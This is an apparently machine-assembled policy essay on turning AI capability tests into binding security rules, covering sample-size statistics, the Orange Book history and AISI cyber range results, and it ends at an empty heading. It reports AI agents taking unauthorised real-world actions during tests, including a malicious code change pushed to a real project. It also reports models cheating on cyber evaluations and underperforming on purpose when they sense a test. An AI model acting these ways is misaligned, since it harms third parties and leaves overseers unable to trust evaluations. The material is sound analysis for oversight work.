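# Turning AI Capability Tests into Enforceable Security Standards

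## The steps from a test score to an enforceable rule

An AI capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice through laboratory work in biology. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on their own models, though each law defines such developers differently. Governments also run them. The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test advanced models. In the United States, CAISI, the testing and standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

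A test score alone binds nobody. For governments to turn scores into binding security rules, each rule needs a named party that must comply, a condition that an outsider can check, someone with the right to check it, and a consequence for breach. Most of what exists today is weaker. A technical standard is an agreed written specification for building, testing or managing something, and it stays voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding.

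The need for enforceable rules grew more urgent during 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have entered outside databases without authorisation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, says that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for shared measurements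 and incident reporting protocols.

Much current testing nevertheless depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Legislators who want to change this face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm.

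### Capability, tendency and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) limits capability evaluations to what systems "can and cannot do". How a system tends to behave is a separate measurement, as an accident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates. In late July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools, took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. AISI reported that in one run an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The skill to write that code is a capability, while the rate of 10 in 122 measures tendency and holds only for the test conditions,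 which were unusually permissive. As a trusted tester, AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it stressed that the public does not get the models in this form.

Those filters are one kind of safeguard, a measure that keeps people from misusing or stealing a capable model or keeps the model within its task. The strength of safeguards has to be tested separately. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also much better than Sol at hacking AISI's simulated network. Whether Astra looks more dangerous than Sol or less dangerous therefore depends on which measurement a rule uses.

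"AI security" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean protecting a model from theft or tampering, or protecting everyone else from what the model can do. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers both. It includes guidelines for making AI systems more secure and evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

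The two tasks are connected through the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a test for misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than real attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers get this advantage from privileges such as access to versions without safety training, and a thief with the weights has the same privileges. A rule about what a model may do in public therefore depends on another rule about how well its developer guards the weights.

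### Six links in a chain

A rule based on a test needs six parts, each of which can fail independently: a defined harm, a test that tracks that harm, a threshold, a duty that begins at the threshold, a check on compliance, and a penalty for breaking the rule.

A drafter has to replace a broad harm like "cyber risk" with one specific enough to test, such as "an unskilled person, using the model, takes over the network of a mid-sized company", because the attacker's skill and the target's defences determine which test makes sense. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, assign this job to risk assessment, which identifies harms and decides what is acceptable. Evaluation then measures whether and how often the failures happen. The usual mistake at this step is to miss a harm, because evaluators test only for the threats they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart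 give the example of a language model, trained partly on genomic data, that might identify biological threats no human had listed.

The test must then serve as a proxy for the harm. A virology quiz is easy to run, but it measures knowledge, and a regulator usually wants to know about uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. Measuring uplift requires trials with people, and agreed methods are still being developed; NIST has a draft guide open for comment until 22 February 2027. Even a well-chosen test supports only a limited inference. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set. The score does not support the same prediction about real attacks, because they are not drawn from the set.

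Tests can also become unreliable. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that rules rest on unreliable evidence if they use saturated benchmarks, where leading models all score near the top, or contaminated ones, where test material has leaked into training data. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and underperform on purpose. Once a score decides whether a product can go on sale, developers have an incentive to train for the score. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

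A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some duty or protective measure should begin. Setting one requires deciding how much danger is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. Companies have written their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and lists help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and automated AI research as typical triggers. Public authorities have been slower. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly fixed an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a figure of one in a billion. The paper argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can legitimately choose the number, which seems right, since the choice trades one group's risk against another's benefit. Some laws avoid this decision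 by using a compute threshold, a cut-off in the amount of computation used in training. The EU sets its cut-off at 10^25 operations, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

Crossing the threshold has to oblige someone to act, such as by guarding the weights better, restricting who can use the model, delaying its release, or telling the government. A common weakness at this step is that a rule requires evaluation without saying what evaluation is good enough. El Filali and Bedar find this weakness in several regimes. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and gives little guidance beyond that. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework asks for documented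 test sets and metrics but does not say what would be sufficient. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI evidence in regulatory decisions asks for a credibility assessment but sets no fixed performance levels.

This restraint is defensible because the field moves fast, and a law that named a particular benchmark would soon be obsolete. But without a named benchmark, providers end up defining their own obligation. A company that ran a weak test can say it evaluated its model, and a regulator who disagrees must first establish what counts as the state of the art.

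Checking compliance requires access to the model and the test records. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a policy's enforceability partly on technical feasibility and partly on monitoring, and gives its top monitoring mark to regular audits and reporting. An audit of an AI test has to cover how the test was run in detail, because small choices change the result. A score is almost impossible to check without details such as the model version, the kind of access, the settings, the tools and the budget for each attempt, all of which Carro and colleagues want recorded.

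The sanction is the last step and depends on all the earlier ones. A fine may be too small to matter, or may arrive after someone has already copied the model's weights. A developer facing a serious penalty will also contest each earlier step, arguing that the test did not track the harm, that the threshold was arbitrary, or that there were too few test runs. Arithmetic can answer the objection about the number of runs.

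### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a rule requires that a model succeed in fewer than 10% of its attempts to break into a test network. The developer runs ten attempts, and all of them fail. This is weak evidence that the model meets the rule, because a model with a 10% success rate would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

If a model's true success rate is p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p consistent with ten straight failures at 95% confidence, we set (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still occasionally fail ten times in a row. The ten runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26%, but the rule's limit is 10%.

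To show that the rate is below 10%, the developer needs enough runs for 0.9^N to fall below 0.05. This takes 29 runs, which give 0.047, because 28 give 0.052. The same calculation for a 1% limit gives 299 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure.

| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
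| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The calculation is old and isn't specific to AI. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) describes it as standard procedure for disease control in animal facilities, and derives a shortcut that epidemiologists call the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3 divided by N after N clean trials. The 95% confidence level means that if many auditors used this method, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true rate. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

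The outcome can then depend on who carries the burden of proof. Ten runs without a success are far too few for a developer who must show a rate below 10%, but they also give a regulator who must show a rate above 10% no grounds to act. If the developer must complete 29 runs without a success, a model with a true success rate of 5% would pass only about 23% of the time, even though it is comfortably within the rule. A drafter can make the test less strict by allowing one success, which raises the number of runs to 46. The plan must be fixed beforehand, because a developer who sees a success on run 12 and continues until the total looks better invalidates the method. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which gives the formula behind the table, notes that such stopping rules require a different, sequential calculation.

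The threshold may also be less strict than it sounds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but in practice runs often share a network, a starting prompt and a set of tools. If 29 runs consist of ten different scenarios and 19 near-copies, the valid bound is close to 26%, the bound for ten runs. The worst case is a model that detects it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole session. Every run then depends on that one choice, and Kaur shows that this limits the total information the runs can provide, however many there are.

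The other assumption is full elicitation, meaning that testers have used prompts, tools, training and computing budget to bring out a system's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which the 10% rule would have failed. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, one class of vulnerability. A project named Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. More runs with the original set-up would not have revealed this. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way of knowing that elicitation was complete.

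Kaur's account is more hopeful. Kaur treats a success rate as a property of the model together with the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling method, and therefore focuses on improving the procedure. If a team of attackers extracts harmful output from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one only once in ten, a single failure by that team is nine times likelier with the acceptable model. Kaur calculates that a passive set of prompts, on which a dangerous model produces harmful output once in a thousand and an acceptable one half as often, would need roughly 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence. These figures are illustrative, and establishing them for a real team would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Still, they suggest that a rule should specify the attackers' skill, tools and budget as well as the number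 of runs. Such a rule could certify only that attackers with those resources rarely succeed.

### How a standard gains force

Even if the institutes agree on such a specification, it will not be binding on its own. AISI describes its work as best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to mandate requirements. Someone else has to make the specification binding, and there are several ways to do that.

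The most direct way to make a standard enforceable is to cite it in law. When a statute or regulation names the standard, following it becomes a legal duty. This gives certainty, but it risks locking in a test that will become outdated as models improve.

European product law more often uses a presumption of conformity. The legislation sets a broad requirement, the European Commission asks standards bodies to fill in the detail, and a company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the law. A company may comply in another way, but must then prove that it has. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes how the AI Act relies on this system, with CEN and CENELEC drafting the standards. According to the paper, the standards are unlikely to give explicit guidance on the hard normative choices, given how little scientific agreement there is on acceptable thresholds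 and error rates. *Bounding the Black Box* criticises current AI standards for dealing almost exclusively with process. A company can fully comply with a process standard without showing how often its model fails.

Contracts offer a quicker route, because a buyer can write a test into the terms of sale and refuse to pay, or end the deal, if the model falls short. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* classes requirements that apply only to government purchases as soft tools. That is fair for the market as a whole, since a developer can decline to sell to the government, but a supplier that signs is bound by the terms as it would be by any other contract.

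Courts can give a standard legal force after harm has occurred. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if no statute mentions it. This requires that a standard already exists and that the victim can trace the damage to the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that without agreed hazard levels and matching safeguards, regulators cannot set requirements and courts face more uncertainty over liability.

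Finally, a law can hold a company to its own published plan. California's SB 53 broadly takes this approach. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the state trusts developers to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to verify the claims. The legislature doesn't have to choose a benchmark, and the plan can change as the science does. But the developer chooses most of the steps, from the harm to the threshold, and can reduce its risk of a breach by promising little. Ziosi and colleagues think that how detailed the plans must be is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

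## The US computer security ratings of the 1980s and their successors

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department tried using government purchasing to enforce security standards. It graded the security of commercial computer systems, and government rules then specified which grades agencies were to use. The need arose from time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once. For example, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to process occasional classified missions on mainframes that staff without security clearance also used. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force reported that existing technology could not protect secrets on such a system.

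*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces what followed. The government first paid research contractors to build secure operating systems. In the late 1970s the department switched to writing criteria that ordinary computer companies could meet in their own products. It set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, and in August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, called the Orange Book after its cover. Lipner worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment in those years and reviewed the criteria before publication, so his account is an insider's and partly a vendor's.

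### What each grade required

The criteria set requirements for both features and assurance. Features are things the product does, such as checking passwords. Assurance is the evidence that the features work as intended and that nobody can get around them. The revised edition (Department of Defense, 1985) set out seven classes. The table summarizes each class and gives the number of evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

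| Class | What the product had to show | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the class for products that failed to reach a higher one | none listed |
| C1 | Users can keep others from reading or deleting their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, and clearance rules that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model, and limits on hidden channels that leak data | 6 |
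| B3 | A security core small enough for evaluators to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, plus formal verification of the design | 4 |

The largest step was from C to B. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decided who could read it. A B1 system had "mandatory" controls, which compared the file's label with the reader's clearance, so a user could not pass a secret document to an uncleared colleague even on purpose. A1 required the same features as B3 and ranked higher only because there was better evidence that the product did what its designers intended.

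The evaluators were government staff and people from federally funded research centres. For a C rating, at least two of them spent one to three months rerunning the vendor's tests and devising at least five new attacks. For A1, a team of at least three spent three to six months and devised 25 attacks. Even 25 failed attacks, if they were a random sample of possible attacks, would show only that fewer than about 11% succeed, so evaluations for the higher classes relied mainly on analysis of the design.

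The Orange Book also set guidelines for how fast information could leak through covert channels, which are indirect routes between programs. For example, one program can signal to another by slowing the machine down. The guidelines treated a channel above 100 bits per second as too fast, because many terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. One bit per second is still more than 10,000 characters a day. The department tolerated this because closing the slow channels could be very expensive, and Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), describe eliminating covert channels as infeasible in practice.

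### From a grade to a purchasing rule

A rating did not by itself permit anyone to use a product. The Department of Defense stated that an official still had to approve each installation, taking account of its users, data and surroundings. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains that separate guidance set each system's minimum class according to its "risk index", which rose with the gap between the clearance of the least-cleared user and the sensitivity of the most sensitive data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books* records that a directive made the criteria mandatory throughout the department.

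In 1987 a government committee went further and required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The requirement applied to the agencies, so a vendor that ignored it risked only lost sales. But that risk can be powerful. O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* observes that standards become important very quickly when the government that writes them is also one of the largest customers.

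The first ratings surprised vendors. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe data, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 it received C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the machine too much, but a competing product had it and received C2.

Later disputes were about wording. The C2 rules covered "named objects (e.g. files and programs)", and vendors and evaluators disagreed over whether this included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. The drafters had removed their examples of real systems before publication, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community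 feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1, where the written requirements were minimal. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which were more useful to evaluators than to engineers.

Evaluation was also slow. The centre advised vendors informally while they were designing a product, but the formal evaluation began only when the product and its documents were complete. The product then aged while the team studied its design and source code and spent months testing it. Several vendors went through the process again for later versions. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, but it had still not completed an evaluation by 1990. Some of the delay was commercial, because IBM gave the product away to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

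By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had a rating of B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system that year for lack of a market. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, which had proved awkward as early as the Vietnam War. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes ADEPT-50, a system the Pentagon used during that war. Each new file took on the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, so users kept creating files they could not open again.

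The C2 mandate was more successful, but its results came late. Lipner's totals show 30 evaluations of all classes by the end of 1992 and another 17 in 1994 alone. When the deadline arrived, the NSA was still explaining to buyers how to write the criteria into purchases. The National Computer Security Center's *An Introduction to Procurement Initiators on Computer Security Requirements* (1992) came out that December, and the companion volume on contract language was due in 1993. Lipner mentions no penalty for agencies that bought unrated products, but most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so agencies had few alternatives. The purchasing rule worked when vendors could meet it by modifying existing products, but not when it required a product that only the government wanted.

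### The Common Criteria

The Orange Book was written for large standalone computers, and in 1991 *Computers at Risk*, a National Academies study, described it as "only an interim stage". *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a conference presentation, judged its fixed bundles of features and assurance well thought out but a poor fit for other kinds of product. Replacing them was slow. When the government circulated a draft of new Federal Criteria in January 1993, about 120 organisations sent more than 20,000 comments, according to NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (1993).

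Foreign governments had meanwhile set up their own schemes, partly because the American centre evaluated only US vendors' products. A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that governments adopted in 1999, ended much of this duplication. By 2015, seventeen countries conducted evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

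The Common Criteria separated features from assurance. The vendor writes a "security target" that lists the protections claimed and the conditions assumed, often using a template for that type of product. An evaluator then examines the product against the security target. The assurance levels run from EAL1, which involves basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires formal verification of the design. A higher level means that the claims were examined more thoroughly, but the claims may be modest. If the security target assumes that all users are well-behaved, a high level is little evidence of how the product would withstand a hostile one.

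From the late 1990s, a growing industry of researchers looked for flaws in commercial software, which provided an independent check on the scheme. Lipner reports that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". The scheme's members eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail had brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of features with a specified test for each. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

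### FIPS 140 and the advantage of a narrow test

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, started with a much narrower scope. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. Government-accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST reviews their reports and issues the certificates. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) credits the validation programme, which NIST has run since 1995, with building the market for trustworthy modules.

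The narrow scope helps because much of the test has a right answer. A standard encryption algorithm should produce the same output whenever it is given the same key and input, so two competent laboratories should agree. This leaves less room for the arguments over wording that occupied the Orange Book's evaluators, and allows a government to delegate the testing. The Orange Book's single centre averaged about five evaluations a year. Accredited laboratories add capacity, but they have a conflict of interest because the vendor usually pays the laboratory and can switch to another.

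A FIPS certificate covers only the module, in the version and settings that the laboratory tested. The program around it may still store passwords insecurely or send data to the wrong person. Even a certificate this narrow goes out of date. When a vendor repairs a flaw in a validated module, no laboratory has yet tested the repaired version, so a buyer bound by the rule may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one.

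### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, considers what this history means for AI in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025). He calls standards backed by testing the closest thing computer security has to an answer, but "at best a partial success", and attributes much of the failure to politics and policy. The paper is one of eight case studies for Microsoft, whose overview of the same title adds Baker's remark that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment and are hard to undo later. The Orange Book, for example, grew out of a military need to separate secret from unclassified data on shared mainframes, and its upper classes still reflected that need when customers had moved on to networked computers.

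The warning about speed applies even more to AI. Testing alone could take six months for an A1 product, and a frontier developer may replace its leading model sooner than that. Regulators could instead certify the developer's procedures, which is quicker but does not measure how a particular model behaves. Or they could require short tests that the developer repeats for each version. These are also quicker, but they provide weaker evidence, as did the tests that the Common Criteria fell back on.

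In other respects the analogy is weak. Orange Book grades measured how well a product protected its users, while AI capability tests measure how dangerous a product could be, so the incentives are reversed. A computer vendor wanted a high grade and had reason to give evaluators whatever they asked for, because missing evidence lowered the grade. An AI developer that faces restrictions above a threshold would prefer a low score, which careless testing produces. Missing evidence then helps the developer, unless the rule makes the developer prove that elicitation was thorough.

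AI evaluators also lack the Orange Book's best source of assurance, a security core small enough to analyse. They cannot yet show from a model's weights that it is unable to break into a network, so they rely on repeated attempts, a method with statistical limits. And better tools can raise a model's measured ability after the test, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2.

Buyers' interests also differ. An agency that bought a C2 system was protecting its own secrets, while one that buys an AI model usually wants the most capable version, and the harm from misuse may fall on someone else. Purchasing rules therefore suit safeguards, such as protection of the model weights, better than limits on capability. RAND also focuses on safeguards, drawing on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to propose ways of improving AI developers' own security. It says such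 a regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The Orange Book had the first three in some form, but little enforcement.

Tech Policy Press proposes that agencies require test evidence with each AI system they buy, as they do for encryption, and that part of what the tests cover be published. It answers the objection that publication helps adversaries by noting that the algorithms protecting federal systems are also public. But a vendor that studies a published encryption test and passes it has built a correct module, whereas a developer that trains a model on published test questions has only made the score less informative.

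Defenders of the older schemes can point to C2, a rating near the bottom of the scale. Most major vendors sought it, and the features it required, such as individual logins and audit records, are now common. Lipner accepts that this makes a stronger case for success, but leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway, and concludes that the schemes' negatives appear to outweigh their positives overall. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more favourable. He says in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast (2025) that standards and testing can take an organisation 80% or 90% of the way, with judgment covering the rest. Martin recalls that around 2018 British telecoms companies asked the government to make its security requests law, because their boards would pay for expensive security only if competitors had to pay too. He also warns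 that requirements set too high keep new companies out of the market. For governments buying AI, this supports requiring a modest minimum of protections that suppliers already know how to build. The C2 mandate is the best evidence that purchasing power can get suppliers to provide them.

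## The UK cyber range tests and OpenAI's Critical rating

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an AI model tries to break into without human help. It tests how well the model attacks, whereas Orange Book evaluators tested how well a product resisted attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities. The attacker starts with basic network access and must complete a long series of steps. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. The results bear on a danger rating that OpenAI had given its own models, and on a duty that the company had set for itself in its policy.

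### The result

AISI's early cyber tests adapted public "capture the flag" exercises, self-contained hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of the harder ranges that followed, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and gentic.news reports that the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

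That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as a network divided into corporate, management and research areas, belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research area, and they had no instructions on how to do it.

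| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러*). If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs put its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But every run attacked the same network, so this figure does not apply to other networks.

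Several conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. The range had automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

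The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. The lack of old systems may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a typical company, since real intruders often get in through them.

### From the result to the rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra protection. It rates dangerous cyber ability as High or Critical, and SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models received a High rating. OpenAI says a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

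The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set different requirements for the two ratings. Before release, a High model needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needed them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. The company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

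In August 2026, while still preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical capability. It released the model in September with further safeguards. OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests for prohibited cyber help and applied a stricter limit to accounts it considered higher risk. It also made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, which matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The safeguards OpenAI lists for internal use are monitoring of the model's complete working record, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block employees from using the model. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work.

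GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so OpenAI evidently judged its safeguards sufficient. The framework did not require any outsider to agree.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the Zero Energy results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The results also fit the second route to Critical fairly well, since the models had only a broad goal, worked without help and found attack paths that AISI had not planted. It is less clear that the target was hardened, because its design had passed a review involving the NCSC but the finished network lacked defenders and one standard protection. By contrast, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit high-impact flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings may be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning in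 either.

### What a regulator could write down

Much of AISI's test could go into a rule almost unchanged. A regulator could specify the network, the number of runs, the budget for each run, the attacker's starting access and the absence of safeguards. It could also set a threshold, so that a duty begins if, say, a model takes control of the network in at least 3 of 12 runs for less than $500 each.

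A developer could contest each of the words "hardened", "novel" and "many". Naming a particular range avoids that argument, but the rule then covers success on that range instead of the wider danger it represents. Developers could also train for a published range, which is less of a problem for the NSA's classified cyber threshold.

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is easier to turn into law than it looks. A rule could presume that a model has crossed the threshold once it solves a named cyber range, unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, as OpenAI voluntarily did in August. The regulator would not have to show that one simulated network resembles thousands of real ones.

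Turning a rating into a legal duty is the hardest step to write, because the duty must define which safeguards are sufficient. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests. A regulator would need to decide which tests to use, what refusal rate to demand, and how far monitoring can compensate for the requests that the model does not refuse. Britain currently has no such requirement, and the NCSC's advice to potential victims imposes nothing on the developer. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) tells organisations in general that the models have changed their risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants them to reassess their resilience now.

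### Turning many scores into one level

A single range gives a yes-or-no result. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a method for placing a model on a scale. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and calculate the success rate at each level. The rate usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero as difficulty increases. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%.

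If a model succeeds in 100%, 90%, 45%, 12% and 3% of its attempts at levels 1 to 5, drawing straight lines between these points puts it at about level 4.2 with a 10% cut-off and about level 2.9 with a 50% cut-off. The lower cut-off suits security better, since an attacker who fails can usually try again. But it requires more testing, because telling a 12% success rate from an 8% one takes hundreds of runs.

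The level means little without a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants to do and which abilities that would take. Irregular notes that different combinations of abilities can usually achieve the same goal, each with its own minimum levels. An AI model poses the threat if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. If the concern is an AI agent attacking large company networks on its own, skill at writing deceptive emails doesn't matter by itself, but the risk changes sharply once the model also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

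Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show why this choice matters. On Irregular's sets of individual tasks, Astra had a perfect average both for simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, and for finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol averaged 85%. In evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. A regulator worried about poorly monitored networks would see that Astra had reached the top of both attack scales. But when an attacker must stay hidden, the ability most likely to limit the attack is evasion, which had hardly changed.

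Irregular leaves the threat models for future work and recommends tailoring them to each organisation's concerns. That is reasonable advice for a company managing its own risk. In a binding rule, the regulator would have to set the combinations, because a developer that chose its own could leave out a combination that its model met.

### What could make the scores misleading

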